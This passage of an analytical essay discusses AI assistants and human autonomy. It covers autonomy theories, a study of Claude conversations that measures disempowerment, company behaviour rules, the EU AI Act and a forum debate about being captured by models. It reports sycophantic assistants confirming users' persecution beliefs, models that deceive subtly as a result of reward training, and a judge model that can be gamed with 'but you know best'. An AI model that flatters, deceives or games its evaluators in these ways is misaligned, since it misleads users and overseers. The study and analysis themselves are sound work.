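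A user can hold a false belief and still make a choice that is their own. Someone who is wrong about which country the assistant's servers are in has normally lost no autonomy. False beliefs matter when the decision depends on them, particularly when someone else has encouraged the mistake. The recipient in case 3 may have such a belief if she agrees to a date because of jokes she wrongly thinks the sender wrote.

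Disclosure may not be enough to correct these beliefs. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in the clouds, and suggest that people may respond to the apparent mind even when they know they are talking to a computer. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, warn that users also assign chatbots social roles that their abilities don't justify, which can lead to unwarranted trust.

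### Other people, and the values themselves

The theories so far concern what goes on in one person's head. Relational theories also consider her social conditions. According to causal versions, people develop the abilities that autonomy requires through relationships with parents, teachers and friends. If so, an assistant should avoid crowding out those relationships, and it might even help people develop those abilities. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions Anderson's idea, which draws on social models of disability, that technology and buildings can be part of the "scaffolding" for an autonomous life.

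On constitutive versions, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people have actual power over the choices that shape their lives, so a slave lacks autonomy however contented he is. On this view, users must be able to turn down advice without serious penalties. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, an AI system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk losing their licences and even being prosecuted. They still make the final decision, but they have little power to go against the system's advice.

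Some relational theorists emphasise self-trust, which the manager in case 4 has lost. Self-trust isn't always deserved, so she needs confidence that matches her ability. An assistant that praised her judgement until she stopped checking anything would restore her self-trust but leave her worse off. The users in case 3 may lack self-trust too, if they have come to think that only the assistant can word their feelings.

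The earring's wearers meet some of the conditions that relational theories set for autonomy, but not others. They have families and the respect of their communities, and no other person controls them. But the earring gains more power over their lives than any master, and a wearer who regrets it every time she disobeys soon learns not to trust herself.

Substantive theories hold that autonomy depends partly on what people value or on their attitudes towards themselves. On strong versions, some preferences, such as a preference for servility, cannot be autonomous however carefully someone has reflected on them, so neither the Deferential Wife nor a wearer who prefers to obey the earring in everything would be autonomous. On weak versions, autonomous people can value anything, but they must have certain attitudes towards themselves, such as self-respect.

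Strong versions are risky for a developer to adopt, because someone has to decide which preferences don't count as the user's own. Stoljar describes Uma Narayan's work on the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India where women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women know that this limits their education and movement, but they value the standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating them as dupes. An assistant that corrected their values would impose its developer's values on them. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that defining autonomy partly by social conditions leads to perverse conclusions, including about when paternalism towards oppressed people is acceptable.

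An assistant that refused to answer the manager in order to protect her autonomy would be paternalistic in the same way, since she is a competent adult who has asked for an answer. But giving people what they already prefer isn't neutral either. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) points out that people's behaviour shapes their preferences, as well as the other way round. Someone who lets an assistant choose her music for a year may come to like what it chooses. The weak versions are easier to apply, because an assistant can treat users as capable of deciding for themselves without judging what they decide.

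### Thinking for oneself, by degrees

The philosopher Immanuel Kant's call for people to use their own reason is a poor ideal if it means working everything out alone. Hardwig's patient who overrules her doctor thinks for herself but reaches the wrong conclusion. Nobody could follow the ideal completely anyway, because people reflect in a language they learned from others.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, start from Kant's call and reject both extreme and weak forms of epistemic egoism, the view that one should rely on oneself rather than others for one's beliefs. They describe epistemic autonomy as a set of features that people can have to different degrees:

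- figuring things out oneself
- trusting others for good reasons
- forming beliefs in ways that don't bypass one's own abilities
- believing conscientiously

The same tool can affect two people's autonomy differently. In one of Bracker and van Woudenberg's examples, nine-year-old Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses the writing tool Grammarly, while Agnes the professional editor keeps a high degree of it. The editor can presumably tell a good correction from a bad one, which the child can't yet do. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent on the tool while still believing in their own competence.

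Kant's call to think for oneself survives as a responsibility for how one uses other people's knowledge. Nobody can step back from all of her beliefs at once, and *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* argues that autonomy requires only that a person be able to question any one of them while relying on the rest. A user who asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together and then checks the official leaflet is using her own reason, though she has done no pharmacology. She would not be using it if she accepted the answer because it sounded confident.

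A person can have more autonomy in one part of life than in another. Buijsman and colleagues call this domain-specific autonomy, and argue that losing it in one task can increase a person's autonomy overall. A programmer who can no longer write certain code alone may produce better software with an assistant, and so have more control over what she set out to build. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or control over their own values. They suggest that lost competence may return once the assistant is gone, but that a change in values is hard to detect and harder to undo. Someone who does discover the change has two conflicting sets of values and no easy way of telling which are hers.

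The manager in case 4 could let an assistant handle routine contracts and gain time for work she cares about more. It is much harder to see what she would gain by letting it judge for her whether her friends are kind. The users in case 3 who want someone to know and like them are in a similar position, because the task they hand over is close to the goal itself. The earring takes over every domain, so its wearer has none left in which to become more autonomous. This seems the best explanation of what is wrong with the earring, since it applies even if the earring makes no mistakes and its wearers are happy.

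Whether a trade is good also depends on the tool's design. Buijsman and colleagues compare AI systems with MRI scanners. Radiologists learn to recognise known ways a scan can go wrong, such as a patient failing to hold their breath, but a wrong answer from an AI usually has no such sign. Among other things, they propose a warning when a question is unlike anything in the system's training data, though they acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking.

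Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people a task of their own instead of having them correct the AI. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports than when they wrote the reports themselves. In a breast-screening trial, by contrast, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and the hospital did further tests if either raised a concern. This was more efficient than using two radiologists and detected more cancers, and the radiologist kept practising reading images. Where work can't be divided this way, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI. To guard against unnoticed changes in values, they propose deliberate friction, meaning design choices that slow users down and prompt them to reflect.

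### Standards a designer could break

Each of these theories suggests a standard for assistants, but a standard is of little use to designers unless they can tell whether they have broken it. A confirmation button doesn't show that users are in control. Yang argues that they must be able to revise directions they gave earlier as well as make the final choice. The table lists eight candidate standards that a designer could test.

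| Standard | Where it comes from | A designer has broken it if |
|---|---|---|
| Users stand by what they do with the assistant's help | Endorsement | A week later, users disown these actions more often than similar ones they took alone |
| No influence depends on users' ignorance of it | History | The assistant uses an undisclosed method that most people reject when someone describes it to them |
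| Advice follows the facts | Responsiveness to reasons | The assistant's verdict changes when the user's stated opinion changes and the facts don't |
| No decision rests on a false belief about the assistant | Responsiveness to reasons | Users confide in it or follow its advice because they think that it is a person |
| Users can change direction | Responsiveness to reasons | The assistant acts on an old instruction after the user has replaced it |
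| Users can refuse | Relational theories | Turning down advice or leaving brings a penalty, or pressure to stay |
| Users are treated as capable of deciding | Weak substantive theories | The assistant discourages users from deciding for themselves in matters they can judge |
| Users keep the skills they want or need | Domain-specific autonomy | After months of use, they do worse without the assistant than similar people who never had it, in a skill they wanted to keep or need for checking it |

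The standards omit strong substantive theories because a designer could test them only after someone had listed which preferences are unacceptable. The standards also leave some choices open, such as how large a difference counts as a breach. They protect users but not third parties, so protecting the recipient in case 3 would require a further rule about disclosure.

An assistant could meet most of these standards and still break an important one. The earring clearly breaks the standard on skills, and probably also the one on hidden influence, because its warning leaves out the effect on the brain. The manager's assistant breaks the standard on following the facts. A designer could discover this in an afternoon by submitting the same contract twice with opposite opinions attached, but it would take months to find out whether the manager has lost the ability to read a contract alone.

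## Autonomy standards in use: measurement, company rules and law

Researchers need real conversations, not just tests of an assistant, to measure how often its users end up with beliefs or choices that aren't their own. Usually only the developer can look at those conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They first had to decide what would count as a loss of control.

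### Situational disempowerment

Their term is situational disempowerment. As in the forest example, it has three parts: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values. The researchers chose "situational" because privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they needed a concept that applies to one situation rather than a whole life. By this definition, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values is empowered within it. Oshana, who denies that a contented slave is autonomous, would find this definition too lenient.

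The definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they can do. Someone whose AI-drafted comment on the forest misstates her view has been let down, even though she could have written her own. Losing a skill, as the navigator with GPS did, counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to know what she values or to act on those values.

Deference isn't a harm in itself. Children defer to their parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. Sharma and colleagues ask where deference leads, though they think it is riskier without informed consent. This seems right, because a measure that counted all deference would mostly count ordinary behavior.

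They also refuse to list good values. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that replaced a user's values with better ones would still disempower her.

### How they rated the conversations

A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the study mostly measures the potential for a conversation to distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. A doctor has this potential with every patient, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but whether any harm follows depends on how the doctor behaves.

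A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, occasionally asking the assistant's opinion is rated mild, regularly asking things like "tell me if I'm a good person" is moderate, and saying "I only trust your ethical guidance", for example, is severe. For conversations rated moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

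| What the model found | Share of conversations | Rough number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of actions that went against the user's values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

The signs of actual distortion also came from conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing the second figure by the first doesn't show that most of the severe conversations do damage. The study found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but Sharma and colleagues don't take that as proof that there was none, since people can lose touch with their values for years before they notice.

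These rates are low, but with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. That calculation assumes that other assistants have rates similar to Claude's, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

The rates also depend on what people use the assistant for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the rate was under 1%. If half of all conversations were about relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would be at least 4% without any change in the model's behavior.

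When the researchers compared Opus with human raters, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is limited evidence that its severe ratings are accurate, because a rater that marked every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all except the severe ones, which are the ones in the headline figure. Severe conversations are also rare, so even a small error rate could inflate the count. If Opus wrongly rated 0.05% of harmless conversations severe, that would produce about 750 false alarms, or two-thirds of the 1,140. The screening step, by contrast, lowers the count, because it lost a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers say their results give a broad picture, not a precise count.

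Two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, list Anthropic as their employer, and Anthropic's models rated conversations with Anthropic's models. The findings are unflattering to the company, so deliberate softening seems unlikely. A shared blind spot is more plausible, since a model that tends to agree with users may fail to detect when another model agrees too readily. The researchers have published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on conversations with their own models, but outsiders can't recheck the original conversations.

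### What happened in them

Assistants distorted users' beliefs most often by agreeing with them, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users who suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them described ordinary events, and the assistant answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The next most common problem was false precision about things nobody could know, usually what another person was thinking. The manager in case 4 raises the same subject when she asks whether her friend meant to be rude.

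With value judgements, the assistant typically judged someone who wasn't there, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. With actions, the assistant most often wrote a complete script, as in case 3. Conversations about beliefs tended to escalate, with each confirmation becoming the basis for a bigger claim, whereas users who wanted judgements or scripts mostly came back for more of them.

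In most of these conversations, the user asked for what may have harmed them. This fits dependence fairly well, but it fits manipulation poorly if manipulation requires a plan. Among users with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter had no working support from other people, because it was absent, they were estranged from it, or they had rejected it. But the persecution cases don't fit neatly under dependence either, since the assistant's agreement misrepresented the evidence and exploited a weakness in the user's judgement.

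Some of these users acted on their new beliefs by ending relationships, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators, and some lost money or damaged their health. Most continued to express these beliefs rather than regret. A user's regret can help identify a message she wishes she hadn't sent, but not a false belief she still holds.

### Why users liked them

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Where there were signs that distortion had actually happened, ratings were above average if users had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs.

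It makes sense that people who regret a message give a thumbs-down and people who have just had a suspicion confirmed give a thumbs-up. But the ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

To find out whether post-training could make the problem worse, the researchers tested a preference model. They picked 360 prompts likely to provoke disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then selected the response the preference model rated highest from increasingly large sets of these responses. Selecting from a larger set optimises harder for the model's ratings, so if the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected responses would rise.

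The share barely changed, so this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, had little effect on disempowerment in either direction. That is better than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also means ordinary training of this kind may not fix the problem.

The model that judged the test's answers sometimes passed one answer and failed another with identical advice, only because the first added something like "but you know best". Training an assistant to satisfy such a judge might only teach it to add such phrases.

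### Whether the problem is growing

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The sharp rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, whereas a new model would probably cause a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise either, because the rates also rose within those topics.

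The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 5 out of 100 rated conversations have potential for distortion and 45 are complaints about basic failures, such as code that doesn't run. If the model improves and only 15 people have such a complaint, the total falls to 70 and the share with potential for distortion rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the assistant treats people the same way. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Sharma and colleagues think several causes probably contributed and don't attribute the rise to any one of them.

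None of these figures tracks the same person across conversations. The manager in case 4 might check one clause on Monday and a friend's remark on Thursday. Each conversation would look mild at most, even if she trusted none of her own judgements by the end of the year. The researchers recommend interviews, analysis of many sessions with the same user, and randomised trials. Such trials are feasible, and the researchers cite two that studied sustained use of AI. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to well-being. The researchers also suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users and developers could train on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction.

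### What the companies promise

Companies have begun to publish rules for how their models should behave. Claude's constitution came out in January 2026, after the conversations in the study took place. It covers manipulation, independent thinking and reliance. Under its rules, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

Anthropic wrote the constitution for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and says that some specialised models "don't fully fit this constitution". The constitution can also change. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post by the blogger thezvi, points out that the document doesn't say who has to approve changes, but argues that it is far too early to make changing it difficult.

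OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI says its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". This is close to a rule for independent thinking, and it seems to forbid the slanted autocomplete.

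But the Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developers who build products on its models, then those of users. Most of the document consists of guidelines that developers and users can override. Customers need this freedom. A debating club, for example, may want a model that argues only one side. But it also means that a principle protects the student in case 2 only if the company that makes his writing tool can't override it.

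*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" among the rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec that nobody can override. A charge for driving into a city is a political question, so the rule might apply, but it covers only "targeted" manipulation. A tool that singles out students with worries about air quality is targeting them, but one that suggests the same sentences in favour of the charge to everybody may not be targeting anyone, even though it would reach more people.

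In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist Code of Conduct for consultation, which *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) puts at 37 pages. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was not yet using the code to train models and planned a revised version around the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. The code's overriding aim is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. Among other things, it prohibits help with chemical or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and attempts to evade human oversight.

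Human control over AI and a user's control over her own mind are different goals. A model that never evades oversight could still tell the manager every day that she is right. An assistant that carefully protects a user's independence could also be dangerous if its developer couldn't stop it.

Microsoft also addresses manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has a capability threshold for "harmful manipulation" alongside those for weapons and loss of control. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do if someone misused it. This is useful to know about a system that could run a persuasion campaign, but an assistant can agree with people too often without any unusual capability.

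Together, the companies' rules set higher standards than most human advisers write down. Their weakness is that each company writes and interprets its own rules and, for the most part, decides whether it has kept them. A user who thinks her assistant has broken a rule can complain or switch to a competitor.

### The European ban

Law can do more than that, at least on paper. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. All of the following have to be true:

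1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below people's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or a group.
4. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
5. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
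6. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An assistant easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to apply to influence that nobody planned, because it includes the word "purposefully". If that word refers to a person's intention, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* reads it, the ban doesn't cover flattery that a model learned from thumbs-up clicks. But an effect alone can satisfy the third condition, and according to the Act's preamble, nobody need intend the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, and don't treat such techniques as automatically outside the ban.

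A developer's knowledge may also matter. Before April 2025, OpenAI could say that it hadn't foreseen what its new reward signal would do. A company that rewarded the same clicks today, after the GPT‑4o episode and the study of Claude, would find it harder to call the resulting flattery an accident. A court would have to decide whether that makes the flattery purposeful.

Slow influence may be able to meet the harm threshold. The preamble mentions harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests in particular. It also mentions harms that accumulate over time, though in a passage about exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which a neighbouring provision bans. The fifth condition is harder to meet because it requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. If the manager signs a bad contract after a year of being told she is right, someone would have to show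 that without the assistant she would have read it differently or called a lawyer. That would be hard to show because no single conversation made the difference and she can't repeat the year without the assistant.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), Joshua Krook similarly argues that although the Act covers harms that build up over time, it is unlikely to prevent those that come from prolonged conversations with chatbots, as when a chatbot reinforces someone's low mood over weeks or months.

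The words "or a group" might help a regulator prove distortion, because an experiment can show that a tool moved its users' average opinion by half a point without showing whose opinion it moved. But the ban concerns decisions and significant harm. A slightly more favorable opinion of a congestion charge is not a decision or a significant harm, and a regulator who called it harmful would be taking sides on the charge.

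Gradual influence without a planned aim could therefore meet the harm threshold if it led to an identifiable loss. For example, a user might give up her job and home because an assistant kept agreeing that her colleagues were spying on her. She would have lost money, and probably her health, and the transcript could help explain her decision. Even then, the case would depend on what "purposefully" means.

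### The rules and the four cases

The table below applies these standards to the four cases. The entries for the law are judgements about how its conditions fit each case, rather than court rulings.

| Case | The Claude study's ratings | Company rules | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed phrases | Nothing to flag | No obvious breach | Not covered: no impaired decision and no significant harm |
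| Slanted autocomplete | Moderate if the rater knew of the slant, but a transcript wouldn't show it | Against OpenAI's principle on agendas, unless the tool's maker can override it | Probably deceptive, but significant harm is hard to show |
| Scripted messages | Moderate or severe | Fail Anthropic's test if the user wouldn't endorse the reliance | Unlikely: the user asked for the script |
| Constant check | Mild in each conversation | Fails Anthropic's test if she would reject the reliance on reflection | Doubtful: no clear purpose, and cause is hard to prove |

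The law fits the slanted autocomplete less well than one would expect for the clearest case of manipulation. The ban is aimed at serious harm to people, and the student has only changed his mind about a road charge. The client who paid for the slant might also cite the preamble, which says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law. But a disguised advertisement would have trouble meeting that condition.

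People outside the company can easily check some of the standards that theories of autonomy suggest. Anyone with an account can test whether an assistant's advice follows the facts, or whether the assistant pleads with users who try to leave. Checking for a slant takes more work, because a tester has to collect many suggestions and look for arguments that never appear. If the suggestions differ from user to user, perhaps only the company can check for one.

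Applying other standards requires the company's records. Only a developer can follow the same users for months and ask whether they still stand by what they did. Those records show only what users do with the assistant, so even a developer can't tell from them whether people have lost a skill. The Claude study wasn't designed to look for lost skills, and its definition would exclude many of them.

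None of these measurements include the person who receives the scripted messages. She took no part in the conversation with the assistant, so she can't rate it or express regret in the transcript. Sharma and colleagues say that future work should examine how users may disempower other users through what they do with AI, but she may not use an assistant at all.

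## Whether the inevitability of influence weakens the case for concern

Rules about AI influence assume that it deserves more attention than the influence of newspapers, colleagues or friends. A sceptic may reply that something shapes every mind, so a user who gives up her assistant only leaves the job to other sources. This reply is hardest to answer when the worry is about capture, a state in which long exposure to a source has shaped a person's judgement so far that she can no longer assess that source independently. Here is the argument in full:

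1. Long exposure to any source changes a person, whatever her attitude to it.
2. Everyone has long exposure to some source.
3. So nobody judges from an uncaptured position.
4. So capture by an AI assistant is no special cause for concern.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One writer who defends the first premise even treats it as a reason for more caution.

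### A researcher and his subject

Gabriel Alfour and davidad, an AI safety researcher who writes under that name, discussed the problem in a 2026 dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Alfour wants AI development to slow down. davidad disagrees, though he used to be more pessimistic about AI. He believes that somewhere between GPT‑4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models went from only mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He says his confidence that there is one such thing to grasp returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it", and admits that this should make some readers very suspicious.

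He may have learned something true from the models, or they may have shaped his judgement until their outputs seemed wise. He can't easily tell which by introspection, because both would feel like learning.

Alfour thinks people "fine-tune" their brains on whatever they interact with, much as developers fine-tune a model by training it further. Someone who always sees B after A will think of B whenever she sees A, whatever she believes about the connection. Someone who inspects thousands of portraits of Joe Biden will develop a taste in them. People who spend a lot of time with anyone, even someone stupid, start to imagine that person's reactions when they think something over. Alfour says that the brain has almost no guardrails against this, and that intelligence doesn't help. When a reader suggested that holding one's views lightly might be enough, Alfour answered that even a very detached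 person who has seen B follow A a thousand times will expect B after A.

Experiments partly support this. In a picture-guessing game run by Yakura and colleagues, people adopted a chatbot's words, almost always without noticing, but in a study by Jiang and colleagues, people who debated a chatbot barely changed their minds. The effect of exposure can range from almost nothing to capture, the extreme case.

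Alfour doesn't think AI is unique in this respect. Alfour's examples of capture include public intellectuals who come to think what their audience wants, academics who research whatever is fashionable, and people who lose thousands of hours to pursuits they later regret. Capture is "the default outcome" for people who take no precautions, even if they make no mistake. That is a reason to take precautions, just as people brush their teeth because they would otherwise decay.

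davidad agrees that talking to models changes people, and says he deliberately amplified the effect on himself in order to learn more from the conversations. He would have stayed away from models if his own epistemic integrity had been his main aim. But he thinks it matters more that humanity avoids a catastrophe as superintelligence emerges, and that he is unusually well suited to understanding what goes on inside these systems. A doctor who treats infectious patients makes a similar trade. He tries to limit the risk by doubting both that a model's statements are true and that they reflect anything the model robustly "believes", and by comparing how different models respond in the same context. He also wants some people, particularly very moral and mentally healthy ones, to remain uninfluenced by models, so that they can take part in a more legitimate process of approving ideas of the good.

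So davidad accepts the first premise but doesn't conclude that capture is harmless. If he thought it was harmless, he would have no reason to want anyone to stay away.

### Choosing how to be shaped

In the comments on the exchange *Dialogue*, someone who appears to be davidad describes taking a week's break from models in late 2024 and talking to people before deciding whether to continue. The commenter thinks it is probably too late to become suspicious once models have shaped someone, since a person who tries to act as if they hadn't will be in conflict with herself. The commenter thinks it is better for users to shape the interaction while it is going on, by insisting on honesty, learning to detect increasingly subtle deceptions and pushing back on them, so that the overall effect is "a deal you endorse".

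A user who tells her assistant to argue against her will probably learn different things than one who lets it flatter her. But a user's approval of an influence, which seems to justify it, may itself be a result of that influence. She could reduce this problem by writing down, before she starts using the assistant, which changes in herself she would regard as bad, and giving the list to a friend.

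Alfour calls the advice harmful because it includes learning to detect ever subtler deceptions. A user who stops finding them may only have reached the limit of what she can notice. The same would be true if she were dealing with a person or a company whose lies grew subtler each time she objected. It would be more reassuring if she objected to a couple of lies and no subtler ones followed. Alfour compares her to a developer who trains a model against the test meant to catch its misbehaviour, which may teach the model to pass the test without behaving better.

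How much a user learns from finding no deceptions depends on what share of them she would catch. Suppose one conversation in five contains a deception. A user who catches 90% of them has about a 2% chance of finding none in 20 conversations (0.82²⁰), so if she finds none, deceptions have probably become rarer. A user who catches 10% will find none about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰), so she learns very little from finding none. Users don't know their own detection rate because they can't count what they missed, but someone else could measure it by planting known deceptions in a set of transcripts and counting how many the user finds.

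Alfour goes further and says that finding no more deceptions is much better evidence that the user has reached the limit of what they can detect than that the model is honest. That depends on how likely honesty seemed beforehand, because the user would find nothing in either case. In a reply that again appears to be his, davidad says he never claimed the deceptions end. He still meets subtle ones every day and blames them on how developers train models with rewards. He believes he can perceive a tendency towards truth-seeking beneath them, and he expects it to become dominant if models improve themselves freely. He may be right, but long exposure to the models could have distorted that perception.

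### Shaped by something, captured by this

The third step, that nobody judges from an uncaptured position, can mean two things. It may mean that everyone is captured by some source or other. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from the two premises alone, since a source can change a person without capturing her. Or it may mean that nobody can independently assess an AI assistant. That would make worry about assistants rather pointless, but it doesn't follow from everyone being captured by some source. A lawyer who has spent thirty years among other lawyers may be unable to see her profession as outsiders do, but she can still tell the manager in case 4 that the assistant has misread a clause.

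People shaped by different influences can correct each other's errors, which is how a society of biased people finds things out. This correction weakens if most people come to rely on the same few models and share the models' errors. The argument that influence is inevitable therefore overlooks one of the better reasons to worry about assistants, which is that they could reduce the variety of influences on people.

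The same two premises would also support the same conclusion about a cult, or about a school that teaches children to revere the dictator. Few people think such indoctrination is harmless because the children would have grown up with some set of beliefs anyway. Without it, they might have had beliefs they could question, parents and teachers who disagreed with each other, and no punishment for changing their minds.

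A sceptic might make the weaker claim that people should apply the same standards to every source. That is fair, since a critic who objects when an assistant always agrees with the manager, but not when a friend does, should be able to explain the difference. But equal standards may mean worrying more about friends, newspapers and universities, as Alfour does, rather than less about assistants.

Which source shapes people would matter less if they all ended up in the same place. davidad says that people committed to exploring will eventually converge, even if their starting points determine the route. Alfour replies that many great thinkers were committed to exploring and didn't converge within their lifetimes, and davidad agrees that he wasn't talking about the human scale. So within a user's lifetime, the starting point can determine where she ends up.

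Sources also differ in how directly they reflect something that happened. Alfour calls this "reality juice" and says that lived experience, someone's testimony and a model's claim each have a different amount of it. A gardener whose tomatoes die learns that something went wrong even if everyone approves of her methods, but someone who asks an assistant whether her theory of history is profound gets no such correction. A circle of admirers is no better than the assistant in this respect, and an assistant that runs her code and reports an error is much better than both, so the difference is not between AI and people.

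### Checks that a captured judge can use

Even someone who can't judge a source fairly can arrange for a test that she doesn't control. For example, a chemist who loves her theory can ask a colleague to label the samples so that she doesn't know which is which. This doesn't make her less biased, but it keeps her bias from affecting the result.

Such checks are hard to find for davidad's claim. He thinks that existing benchmarks don't measure a model's goodness well, and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a pretty good sense of a new model in about two hours. If so, the people best able to judge the models have also been the most exposed to their influence.

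In a later discussion on LessWrong, Ivan Vendrov presented this as a dilemma. Either the models have misled davidad about how safe they are, in which case the field should keep a reserve of safety researchers who don't talk to models, or he is right and the technical problem of making AI safe is basically solved. Another participant replied that davidad might simply be overconfident, for reasons unrelated to the models' influence. Vendrov didn't expect conclusive evidence either way.

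Alfour says he expected davidad to change his mind. If people who talk to models for thousands of hours tend to come away trusting them, whether or not the trust is justified, then another person doing so is weak evidence that it is justified. But it isn't evidence that davidad is wrong either. Another participant in Vendrov's discussion pointed out that economists tend to play down what is horrifying about capitalism, and war enthusiasts what is horrifying about war, though both usually understand their subject far better than most people. Ignoring everyone with long exposure to a subject would mean ignoring most of the experts on it.

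A better approach is to let people exposed to models make the claims and have other people check them. One participant, unimpressed by some heavy users' reputation for getting remarkable things out of models, asked for results that someone with less context could recognise as good, such as better software or art. Alfour would give weight to impressions that came from putting models in many real moral situations and classifying what they did. Other people can also check davidad's work on tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author feels about the model. His prediction that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032 is a weaker check, since the people who consider the dilemmas dissolved may be those who have discussed them with the same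 models.

A reserve of people unexposed to AI text would be hard to maintain. One participant in Vendrov's discussion realised that a single heavy user had selected or amplified a substantial share of the model outputs he had seen, and decided to stop reading that person's work. He already read model outputs only when well rested, and either with a partner or after review by someone with a good security mindset. Few people would take such precautions, and avoiding AI text altogether gets harder as more of the web contains it. Avoiding its influence may be hardest for staff at AI companies. Another participant noted that these staff talk to internal models all day among colleagues who do the same, so a distorted idea could reach them from people they have good reason to trust.

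A checker is useful as long as she makes different mistakes from the person she is checking, even if assistants have influenced her too. The manager in case 4 needs a lawyer who reads the contract before seeing the assistant's interpretation of it, but that lawyer can have used assistants before.

### The cafeteria without a neutral order

Economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without removing any options. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She has to put the food in some order, and she could arrange it to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or maliciously try to make them as obese as possible.

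Thaler and Sunstein's real-world example is the American workplace pension. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employees were enrolled unless they opted out, instead of having to opt in. Employers could avoid both defaults by requiring everyone to choose, but many employees would rather not choose, so the requirement is also a way of influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that opposition to all paternalism is in an important respect incoherent. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, from the same year, adds that people's preferences are often ill-formed, which makes them easier to influence through defaults and framing.

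The developer of an assistant is in much the same position as the cafeteria director. Every answer has to put something first and leave something out. Even an assistant that gave equal space to both sides of every question would influence people, by suggesting that the two sides were about equally strong. So complete neutrality is not a reasonable demand, and critics who make it should ask for something else.

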